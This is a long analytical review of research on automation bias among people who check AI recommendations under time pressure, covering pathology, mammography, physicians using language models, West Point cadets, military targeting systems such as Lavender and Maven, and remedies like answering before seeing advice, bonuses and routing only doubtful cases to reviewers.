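If missing a threat is more than 12 times as bad as a needless search, even searching cleared bags at random is worthwhile. But in that case the aid's alarm threshold is probably too high, and lowering it may be cheaper than adding a person.

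A reviewer who makes ordinary decisions slightly worse may still be worth having if she prevents one rare catastrophe. Most experiments can't test this, because their aids make frequent, ordinary errors. The reviewer could also cause the catastrophe, as the Vincennes crew did when they misreported what their instruments showed.

Accountability is a separate reason to keep a person involved. *Beyond AI advice* points out that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be legally and ethically responsible for a decision, and that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-stakes uses. This is a good reason to have someone answer for the system, but a weaker reason to make that person decide every case in seconds, because a reviewer with no time to find an error has little control over the result.

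The strongest argument for a human check is that the person may have information the aid lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema, when an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula, however accurate it usually is. Laboratory experiments tend to remove this advantage by giving the person and the aid the same picture or text.

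Real decision-makers do have such information, but they don't always use it well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk-assessment algorithms, reports that judges often override the algorithms, and that in one study only a subset of judges outperformed the algorithms. A passport officer who has time to ask a traveller about a recent operation may learn why the software failed to match the face, but an officer with two seconds can use only what is already visible.

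## Do trained clinicians and soldiers resist wrong advice better?

Experience and training seem to make professionals less likely to follow wrong advice, but they don't prevent it. Professionals also reject a good deal of correct advice. The effect of time pressure is harder to judge, because most studies of professionals did not compare people who had plenty of time with people who had little. One study that did tested pathology staff with and without a ten-second countdown.

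### Ten seconds to judge a tissue image

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate what percentage of the cells in each image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells. Pathologists usually estimate it quickly by eye, and they often disagree.

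Each person judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had the countdown. The AI was a real system that was very accurate on about half the images and often badly wrong on the others.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
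| Reliance score | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

To count negative consultations, the researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one common genetic test, as the true figure. If the true figure is 30%, someone who changes their estimate from 35% to 20% after seeing the AI's estimate of 15% has gone from right to wrong.

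This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates that people made with the AI, or 7%. In another 29 cases, the AI led someone from the wrong side of the line to the right one. By this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good, even though it made estimates more accurate on average. For example, an estimate that moves from 60% to 22% when the truth is 30% becomes more accurate but crosses to the wrong side of the line.

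Negative consultations were equally common with and without the countdown, but 19 cases in each condition are too few to rule out a difference. The true rate could easily be about four percentage points higher or lower under the countdown.

The reliance score measures how far people moved from their first estimate towards the AI's:

Reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI's estimate|)

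The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its direction. The score is 0 if a person repeats their first estimate and 1 if they adopt the AI's. Someone who first said 20%, saw the AI's estimate of 60% and then said 40% would score 20 / (20 + 20), or 0.5. The average score rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under the countdown, a statistically reliable increase.

The increase may not be entirely due to reliance, though, because people seldom give the same estimate twice. Someone who ignored the AI's 60% but said 20% in the first round and 30% in the second would still score 0.25. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, which would raise the score even if people gave the AI no extra weight. The experiment had no group that judged the images twice without the AI, so it is unclear how much of the score came from inconsistency. Because of this inconsistency, some of the 38 negative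 consultations may also have had little to do with the advice.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. They base the claim about severity on a rise in average error from 19.4 to 27.8 points. Each average comes from 19 widely varying cases, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance, and they did not test it for significance.

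They also point out that pathologists normally face a heavy caseload rather than a time limit on each specimen. Pathologists make this estimate quickly anyway, so ten seconds may not have felt very short. The limit raised the average error of people working alone by less than two points.

The participants adopted an estimate across the 25% line from their own in only 67 of 560 cases. The researchers describe them as largely unwilling to accept AI advice that contradicted them, whether or not it was right. The clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' collection of studies showed the same reluctance.

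### Radiologists with a misleading aid

Other clinicians have been much easier to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers wrote a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists thought came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The experiment compared the effects of correct and incorrect suggestions but did not test time pressure.

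| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Break-even ratio achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 1.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 2.6 |

The last column divides the share of the aid's errors that the radiologists avoided by the share of its correct answers that they lost. If an aid is right on 28 of 40 cases, radiologists need a ratio of 2.3 to match its accuracy. Only the very experienced radiologists reached that, and they would have beaten the aid by only about one percentage point. The groups were almost equally good when the suggestion was right, so experience mainly helped radiologists notice when it was wrong.

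These figures make wrong advice look more harmful than it was. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% includes both the help inexperienced radiologists got from correct advice and the harm from incorrect advice. Nobody measured how well they rated the same images without a suggestion.

Sánchez also notes that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. That doesn't necessarily exaggerate the bias, because frequent errors give people more chances to notice that an aid is unreliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more mistakes from this bias with a consistently accurate aid.

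Omission errors are a separate danger, and the evidence on them has a better baseline. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The typical reader found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when working without it, and 39% when working with it. That drop is large, but the group was small and the researchers had chosen cases with an unusual number of AI errors.

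Results from routine screening are much more reassuring. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and their workload was 44% lower. Overlooked cancers should show up as more cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, but that rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. There was therefore no sign that readers were missing many cancers because the AI gave no warning.

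MASAI shows that the eye-tracking result, which came from cases chosen to induce errors, can't be used to predict what happens in a screening programme. The trial doesn't show that its radiologists were good at resisting wrong advice, because the AI may have given wrong advice too rarely for it to matter much.

Clinicians can also work with a poor aid for years without discovering how poor it is. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before independent researchers had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses see such alerts one patient at a time, so even long experience may not teach them how far to trust the system. They lack the practice with feedback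 that Klein and Kahneman consider necessary for good intuition.

Regular use of an aid might even weaken the skill a reviewer needs to correct it. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it for other procedures. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after. The comparison covered only three months on each side and patients were not randomly assigned, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, they would also be less able to catch adenomas that the AI misses.

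### Physicians advised by language models

Doctors who have been taught about AI can still be misled by its mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they liked. In three of the cases, one group got advice with clinically serious errors that the researchers had inserted. That group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered advice.

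The study did not include physicians who hadn't taken the course, so the course may still have helped. The two groups received different advice but had the same amount of time, so it is unclear whether a rushed doctor would have done worse.

Physicians can also fail to use good advice. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Some could use only ordinary reference materials, and others could also use GPT-4. The typical score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. It is now an old model, so physicians who ignore a current model's advice probably miss an even larger improvement.

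Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians might have written poor prompts, clung to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but they did not test these explanations. Sánchez offers another explanation, that a radiologist can check a flagged patch on a scan by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If so, a deadline should do more damage when the aid gives a conclusion than when it points to a place on an image, because clinicians cannot check a conclusion quickly. None of these trials tested that prediction.

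Some of what looks like automation bias may be a more general tendency to take advice. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, physicians received the same incorrect advice, which some believed came from an AI and others from a human expert. Their diagnoses worsened by a similar amount in both groups. Physicians might therefore make many of the same errors if a confident senior colleague advised them instead of software.

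### Cadets identifying aircraft

The best comparison between future soldiers and civilians comes from Kahn and colleagues, who tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 university-educated civilians of a similar age from nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail. After five untimed practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

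In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and participants read that the adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in untimed practice | 77% | 52% |
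| Changed answer, well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, of easier rounds where the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row adjusts for differences between the groups in practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Cadets gave in to wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

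The real gap between cadets and the public may be larger, because wrong advice can only reduce accuracy when someone's initial answer is right. During practice, members of the public were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. If each group's initial answers in the timed rounds were about as accurate as in practice, the public abandoned roughly a third of the correct answers that the AI contradicted, and cadets about a tenth.

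This result doesn't show what protected the cadets. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military education, including lessons on AI, might have. The cadets were also better at the task, so they had more reason to trust their own judgment. Adjusting for practice scores should account for that, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The groups differed in other ways too, since the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and all the cadets had chosen a military career and passed West Point's selection.

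There is some evidence that cadets were selective about advice and not merely stubborn. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to either group. In this experiment the descriptions had no bearing on whether a particular piece of advice was right, but outside the laboratory a well-tested system usually deserves more trust.

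Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds in both groups, but this figure is probably wrong as a measure of aversion. If it were right, aversion would be a far bigger problem than automation bias. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been correct in about 258 of them. The researchers count 229 cases of aversion, which would mean cadets rejected nearly nine tenths of the correct advice. The count much more likely includes people who already had the right answer and kept it when the AI gave the same one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cadets are harder to mislead, but it provides hardly any evidence about whether they accept enough good advice.

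The study also can't show how time pressure affected either group, because every test round had a time limit and the researchers did not vary the limit separately from how much of the aircraft was hidden.

### Would you approve this strike?

Choosing between two types of aircraft on a screen is very different from deciding whether to bomb a building with people in it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, came closer to the second decision. They built a replica of a real military targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they set out to test whether fears of automation bias were justified and instead found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

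Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the system. The difference was greatest when the strike was likely to cause a lot of harm to civilians and their property. It disappeared when participants got more detailed information about the target.

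The experiment is useful evidence against the assumption, often made by legal scholars, that soldiers will defer to a machine. But it measured which source people preferred, not how carefully they checked the advice. If officers approve 90% of the strikes that human analysts propose and 80% of those that an AI proposes, they trust the AI less, but they might still be approving most of its recommendations with little checking.

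A lower approval rate also does not show that people made the mistake that the term "algorithm aversion" implies. In an invented scenario, there may be no fact about whether the person in the building is a militant, so no one can say that refusing the strike was the worse decision. A careful officer may be right to refuse a doubtful strike that would kill many civilians. Shereshevsky himself calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

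The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey with simulated scenarios. The published summaries mention no deadline. Survey participants can easily be cautious, since nobody will be angry if a target escapes. Officers in a war may have commanders demanding more targets, may have lost friends, and may have already seen hundreds of recommendations that seemed fine. Most of these pressures would make them more willing to approve a recommendation, though an officer who knows that real people will die may also take more care than a survey participant.

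Realistic exercises may not give the same answer as surveys. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that recorded what people did in simulated battlefield situations, whereas earlier work had relied on asking them. The results suggested that people sometimes don't consider an AI system's information at all. This differs from both automation bias and aversion, and surveys would have trouble detecting it because they show people the AI's recommendation and ask for a reaction.

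In war, individual attitudes may also matter less than the rules commanders set. Whether an officer trusts machines makes little difference if the orders are to approve whatever a system recommends after a brief check. Such rules were part of the problem with the Patriot battery in Kuwait, and they are central to the dispute about Israel's use of AI in Gaza.

### Twenty seconds per target?

Lavender is software that the Israeli military used in the war in Gaza to help find suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that it had marked tens of thousands of people as suspects. A source quoted in Longreads (2024) called the human staff a "rubber stamp" and said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target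 was a man.

*The Machine Did It Coldly*, Magzter's copy of the Guardian's story about the same interviews, quotes one officer who handled dozens of targets a day in this way and claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human". Fortune (2024) noted that Abraham's article named none of these sources and that Fortune could not verify their claims.

The Israel Defense Forces rejected the account. They told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. They added that their directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Those directives may well exist, but they don't show how much time analysts actually spent on this.

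The Washington Post published a longer investigation in December 2024, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. The version in the NZ Herald contradicts parts of both earlier accounts. Three people told the newspaper that Lavender scored each person on how likely they were to belong to a militant group, which is hard to reconcile with the military's denial. The article also reports that analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet recommendations from Lavender and a related system, the Gospel. If that is right, the twenty seconds reported earlier can't have been the general rule.

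But the same investigation supports the core of Abraham's story. When the war began, the military went from requiring two pieces of human intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction to requiring one. An officer told the Post that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration, and another source recalled periods when the only required check was that the target was male.

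Kahn and colleagues cite the Post when they conclude that the early reports of decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first goes too far, because the Post's own sources describe checks that could hardly have taken longer than 20 seconds. The checks probably varied a great deal between units and from week to week. Neither investigation gives figures for how often each kind of check took place, and nearly all the sources on both sides are anonymous or have an interest in the answer.

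If the officer who reported spending 20 seconds per target was telling the truth, sixty targets a day would take 20 minutes. Unless other duties filled the rest of the day, the officer could have spent much longer on each one. The officer apparently worked fast because nobody required more, and remarked that it "saved a lot of time". On this reading, Lavender is a poor example of a deadline impairing a reviewer's judgement. The commanders had decided how little checking was enough, and a more sceptical reviewer might not have been allowed to change much.

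Participants in the Israeli experiment knew whether a recommendation came from people or from a machine, and trusted the machine less. The Post also reported, citing former officials, that senior commanders in the real system did not know whether a particular finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. This limits what the experiment can tell us about the real system, because commanders can't be wary of a machine if they don't know it is involved.

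### A thousand targets in a day

AI helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited by Georgia Tech (2026). The forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System together with Anthropic's language model Claude to find targets and rank them by priority. Maven gathers satellite images, intelligence reports and other data in one place and helps staff turn them into proposed strikes.

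Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote during the war that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot, and that AI could turn processes that had taken hours or days "into seconds" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). These statements could both be true whether an officer has an hour to consider what a computer assembled in seconds, or only seconds.

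The strike rate doesn't show which of these happened. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that isn't the time available to review each one. If 20 teams had split the targets and worked in parallel, each team could have spent almost half an hour per target. The military could also have chosen many of the targets long before the war began. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that planning a day of air missions normally takes 72 hours, so officers are unlikely to have picked all of the first day's targets that same day.

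Another often-cited figure is a hundredfold gain in efficiency from exercises by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had needed about 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold cut in the time needed, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe it as a cut in staff. The number of staff may matter as much as time for catching errors. Some of the 2,000 presumably copied data between systems, a step the work is better without, but others would have looked at the target and might have noticed that something was wrong.

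Like the Patriot's record in Iraq, the public accounts leave out the cases in which someone rejected a proposed target, so they don't show whether American officers resisted wrong recommendations.

Shereshevsky thinks the greater danger may be the number of targets AI can find, rather than its errors. The laws of war permit armies to attack lawful military targets but don't require them to, and in the past armies left many alone because they couldn't find them all. In his illustration, human analysts might identify a hundred targets in a year, while an AI system could produce fifty a day. He offers this as a theoretical argument, not a finding. If he is right, destruction could grow enormously even if every recommendation were correct, and reviewers couldn't prevent it by catching the system's errors.

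## What helps a hurried reviewer catch a wrong recommendation?

Most remedies for automation bias are meant to make reviewers think harder before they accept a recommendation, which takes time a hurried reviewer doesn't have. A remedy also has to meet the break-even condition, because anything that makes people doubt an aid can lead them to reject its correct recommendations as well as its wrong ones.

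### Answering before seeing the advice

An aid can show its recommendation only after the reviewer has given an answer. The reviewer then can't simply copy the aid, and has their own answer to compare with the recommendation.

The best test under time pressure is the second experiment in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, in which 316 online participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Participants saw each alien's symptoms and the rules for treating it. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but weaker one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also gave a short reason. Participants had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. Some saw no clock, while others saw two countdowns, one for the whole session and one for the recommended maximum of 60 seconds per alien.

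In the table, the best medicine scores 1 and the weaker one 0.5. "Copied" is the share of wrong or weaker recommendations that people gave as their final answer.

| | Score, no clock | Seconds, no clock | Copied, no clock | Score, clock | Seconds, clock | Copied, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
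| Own answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without time pressure, it made little difference whether people answered before or after seeing the recommendation. Under time pressure, people who answered first copied fewer bad recommendations (44% against 59%) but took 14 seconds longer per alien. Their scores were not reliably higher. There was little room for improvement because only 40% of the recommendations were wrong or weak. Copying 15 percentage points fewer of those affects about 6% of all puzzles, so even if people had found the best medicine every time, the average score would have risen by only 0.03 to 0.06.

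At these speeds, someone who sees the advice first treats about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and scores about 22 points. Someone who answers before seeing it spends longer on each one, so treats about 22 aliens and scores about 17 points. Showing the advice first is better when a queue of patients is waiting. Answering first makes more sense if copying a bad recommendation does unusual harm, or if the organisation needs to know what its staff would have decided alone.

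The time limit in this experiment was also lenient. The clock turned red after 60 seconds, but nobody had to stop, so people who answered first could take the extra time they needed. Under a firm deadline, they would have to shorten either their own inspection or their reconsideration, and it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain.

Answering before seeing the advice may help some people more than others. In an exploratory analysis, the half of participants who copied the most bad recommendations scored 70% on hard puzzles under time pressure when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice first. The other half did about equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. How much people copied in the first ten minutes predicted how much they copied in the next ten, so an aid could in principle use early copying to identify who should answer first, though the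 experiment didn't test such an aid.

Rieger and Manzey's baggage experiments also support giving advice late, since the aid protected hurried people only when it came after they had done their own inspection. But people who have already worked out an answer may ignore good advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs* cites earlier research suggesting that experts pay less attention to a recommendation after they have put effort into their own decision.

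A simpler approach is to give people more time. Rastogi and colleagues found that this reduced anchoring on an AI system's advice. Haduong and Smith describe the extra time as a delay before the advice appeared, while *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs* describes it as a longer time for the task. Either way, the remedy amounts to removing the time pressure.

### When late help comes too late

Working alone first can backfire when time is short for the whole task. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as city councillors. In the scenario, a company had polluted the water supply and was offering money for the clean-up in exchange for an end to lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay on whether to accept the offer. They had either 10 or 30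 minutes, and a chatbot with access to the documents was available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how trustworthy the sources were, and lost points for errors and repetition.

| Access to the chatbot | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
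| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did better than those who got it late. With 30 minutes, the order appeared to reverse, and the paper's abstract describes it that way, but none of the differences between the 30-minute groups was statistically reliable by itself. There is firmer evidence that extra time helped people who started alone much more than people who started with the chatbot.

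People with 10 minutes and late access to the chatbot could use it only for the last 3 minutes and 20 seconds. They added an average of 0.68 arguments then, and 38% said they couldn't use it effectively. People with 30 minutes and late access used it better. They made about as many arguments as people with no chatbot, but their essays were less one-sided, partly because some of them asked it for the case against their own view.

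This result shows how giving advice late, a good remedy otherwise, can fail under a deadline. Late advice is valuable because people have already formed a view and can use the advice to question it. If they have had no time to form a view, they have nothing to question, and they have also missed help they could have used earlier. The study did not test whether people catch wrong advice, and the researchers found no case in their own checks where the chatbot misrepresented a document.

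With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout correctly judged the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents, compared with 44% for people who never had it. Those with the chatbot also remembered less of what they had read. A reviewer who knows the evidence less well is probably less likely to notice a wrong recommendation, though the experiment did not test this.

### Explanations

An explanation is meant to show the reviewer why the aid reached its answer, so that they notice when the reason is bad, but it can also make the aid look competent. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to separate these two effects in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). They had 200 people judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw which features of the car had raised or lowered the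 system's estimate. The researchers altered some of the data so that the system was right only half the time.

Over the 12 tasks, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one after consulting the aid about once on average, and changed a wrong answer to a right one only 0.6 times. This is a poor result, but the aid was no more accurate than chance.

The researchers then used a questionnaire to examine how explanations might affect negative consultations. People who saw explanations found the system somewhat more transparent. Greater perceived transparency was directly linked to fewer negative consultations (−0.26 in the statistical model). But people who found the system transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and both of those were linked to more negative consultations (+0.43 together). Overall, greater perceived transparency was linked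 to more negative consultations (+0.17).

The paper often specifies "perceived transparency", which is different from actually being shown an explanation. The correlation between being shown an explanation and making negative consultations was only 0.105, which could be due to chance with 200 people. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the tasks, so someone who had just followed the system several times might have rated it as competent for that reason. The experiment therefore offers a plausible account of how explanations can backfire, but no clear evidence that these explanations did more harm than good.

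Matschak and colleagues mention no deadline, and their participants took over a minute per car. A deadline could make matters worse, because it takes longer to judge an aid's reason than to see that the aid has given one. Suppose a screener has 12 seconds for a bag and needs eight to search the image and four to compare the result with the aid's label. If a written explanation takes three seconds to read, she has to spend less time searching or comparing. She may search less and so have less evidence for judging the explanation.

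This may be what happened to Haduong and Smith's hurried participants, who had no quick way to check ChatGPT's paragraphs. The explanations in the alien puzzles were better because they gave one condition that supported the system's choice, and participants could look up the rule for that condition. A useful explanation for a hurried reviewer probably points to something they can check faster than they could do the whole task. A red frame on an X-ray does this when the aid raises an alarm, but no frame appears when the aid misses a bomb.

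### Paying people to think for themselves

A reviewer may accept a recommendation they could have improved on because checking isn't worth the effort to them. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, set this out as a formula. Suppose a correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving the case personally takes effort worth λ. A reviewer who cares only about their own pay will accept the aid's answer if:

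Aid's chance of being right ≥ reviewer's chance of being right − λ / (γ + β)

If a reviewer earns 6p for a correct answer, loses nothing for a wrong one and values the effort of working it out at 0.6p, they will give up as much as 10 percentage points of accuracy to avoid that effort. A reviewer who would be right 80% of the time alone will then accept an aid that is right only 72% of the time. This is sensible for the reviewer, but whoever depends on the decision gets a worse one.

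Time pressure raises λ, because time spent on one case can't be spent on the others. In the experiment that tested the formula, people on the standard payment earned about 4p every 12 seconds, so four extra seconds on one picture would cost them about 1.3p. According to the formula, that loss makes it worthwhile to accept the aid's recommendation even when the aid is about 20 percentage points less accurate than they are.

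Giving people a bonus for correctly solving a case themselves can cancel this effect. Holstein and colleagues tested two such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. Everyone saw the aid's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or identify the picture themselves.

| Payment | Pictures finished | Accepted the aid's answer | Accuracy | Accuracy where people beat the aid |
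|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6p per correct answer | 25.4 | 51% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it themselves | 26.9 | 13% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it when the aid was unsure | 23.6 | 20% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer of the aid's answers outright. The bonus for every picture did not make them more accurate, and many seem to have collected it by choosing "solve" and then entering the aid's answer. They did this on 45% of the relevant occasions, compared with 17% when there was no bonus. In some of these cases they must have honestly agreed with the aid, but several participants admitted to exploiting the bonus.

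The targeted bonus raised accuracy by 7 points on the pictures where people could improve on the aid, but people finished fewer pictures. They gave about 15 correct answers in five minutes, compared with about 16 on the standard payment, which makes the bonus slightly worse for a reviewer with a queue.

The accuracy gains are also less certain than the paper suggests. Holstein and colleagues report a highly significant overall gain (t = 5.04) but put its size at 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference of that size should give a t of about 0.5. They seem to have counted the statistical weights as extra participants. By the same calculation, even the 7-point gain could be due to chance, but the drop in acceptance is large enough to be significant under any reasonable test.

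Penalties for wrong answers may not help either. Haduong and Smith also had people judge reviews knowing they would lose 80 cents for each wrong answer. Under this penalty, the share of correct answers that people kept after bad advice fell by 6% when the advice had no explanation and by 8% when ChatGPT had written one. The researchers had expected the penalty to make people use advice more carefully, but people who fear a mistake may find it safer to agree with the machine.

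### Telling reviewers where the aid goes wrong

Reviewers can learn about an aid's past errors before their shift starts, so this takes almost no time from each case. But it is hard to find information that helps with a particular decision.

Knowing an aid's overall accuracy isn't enough, because reviewers also need to know whether the recommendation in front of them is wrong. People in the face-matching experiment knew how accurate their aid was and still rejected its advice too often, while Skitka's students knew that theirs could make mistakes and still followed its wrong instructions.

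General warnings can change behaviour under a deadline. The West Point cadets changed their answers about half as often when they read that the adviser was still being tested, but the warning probably discouraged them from taking good advice as well as bad.

More specific information about where an aid fails should work better. If tests show that baggage software misses knives in cluttered bags, a screener can spend a few more seconds on those bags and fewer on the rest. Audits such as the National Physical Laboratory's can supply this information because they break errors down by type of case. Matschak and colleagues suggest that an aid could display a warning when its explanation may be imprecise "in cases like this". They did not test the idea, and the warning would have to be rare, or reviewers would learn to ignore it.

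A reviewer's own experience with an aid is a poor substitute for such a record. In the alien puzzles, the first two recommendations were set to be correct because earlier work had found that people who see an aid err at the start come to distrust it. Two early errors are very little evidence of how accurate an aid will be over thousands of cases.

### Giving reviewers more time

All these remedies leave the reviewer with the same number of cases. An employer could instead assign each reviewer fewer. Cutting the load from 480 cases to 240 in an eight-hour shift would double the time for each case from one minute to two, but clearing the same queue would take twice as many reviewers.

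Extra time helps most when there is something further to check, such as a second document or a previous scan, and least when people have already seen all they can use. In the face-matching experiment, five times as much viewing time raised final accuracy by only about two points. People solving the alien puzzles without advice gained far more from having no time limit.

Habits formed under time pressure may also outlast it. In the first alien-puzzle experiment, the researchers switched the clock on and off every five minutes for 159 people. Once people had worked with the clock, they kept answering quickly without it. A hospital that halves its caseload may therefore need to retrain its staff as well. It might also remove the countdown from their screens, because a visible clock can evidently make people rush more than the deadline requires. Haduong and Smith's hurried participants used only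 20 of their 30 seconds on average, whereas people with no limit took 30.

Lowering a reviewer's caseload doesn't help if nobody expects a proper check. An Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target, despite apparently having time for longer checks.

### Sending only the doubtful cases

An organisation that can't hire more reviewers can give its current reviewers fewer cases by letting the aid decide the high-confidence cases alone. In an invented example, reviewers have 1,000 minutes for 1,000 cases, and the aid is right on 940. The aid marks 160 cases as doubtful, and those contain 40 of its 60 errors. Reviewers catch 30% of the errors they see when hurried and 70% when unhurried. In both conditions, they overturn 5% of the correct answers they see.

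| | Review everything | Review doubtful cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 1 minute | 6 minutes 15 seconds |
| Errors caught | 18 | 28 |
| Correct answers overturned | 47 | 6 |
| Correct at the end | 911 | 962 |

Results are worse when people review every case than when the aid's answers are used without review, but they improve when people review only the doubtful cases. Most of the difference between the two columns comes from correct answers that reviewers no longer see and so can't change to wrong ones.

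The 20 errors that the aid made with confidence now go unreviewed. If the aid's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 160 cases would contain only about 10 of the errors, and the reviewers would catch about as many errors as they introduced. An aid can also be confidently wrong about one kind of case, or one group of people, and reviewing only the doubtful cases would not reveal this. Reviewing a random sample of the confident cases without haste would guard against this and take a modest amount of extra time.

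### A safe answer when nobody answers

Reviewers will still run out of time on some cases, and the fallback action then determines the outcome. These cases are probably harder than most, because hard cases take longest. With AI models too, the most valuable answers were often the late ones. If the fallback is to carry out the system's own recommendation, many of the cases that most need human review will go without it.

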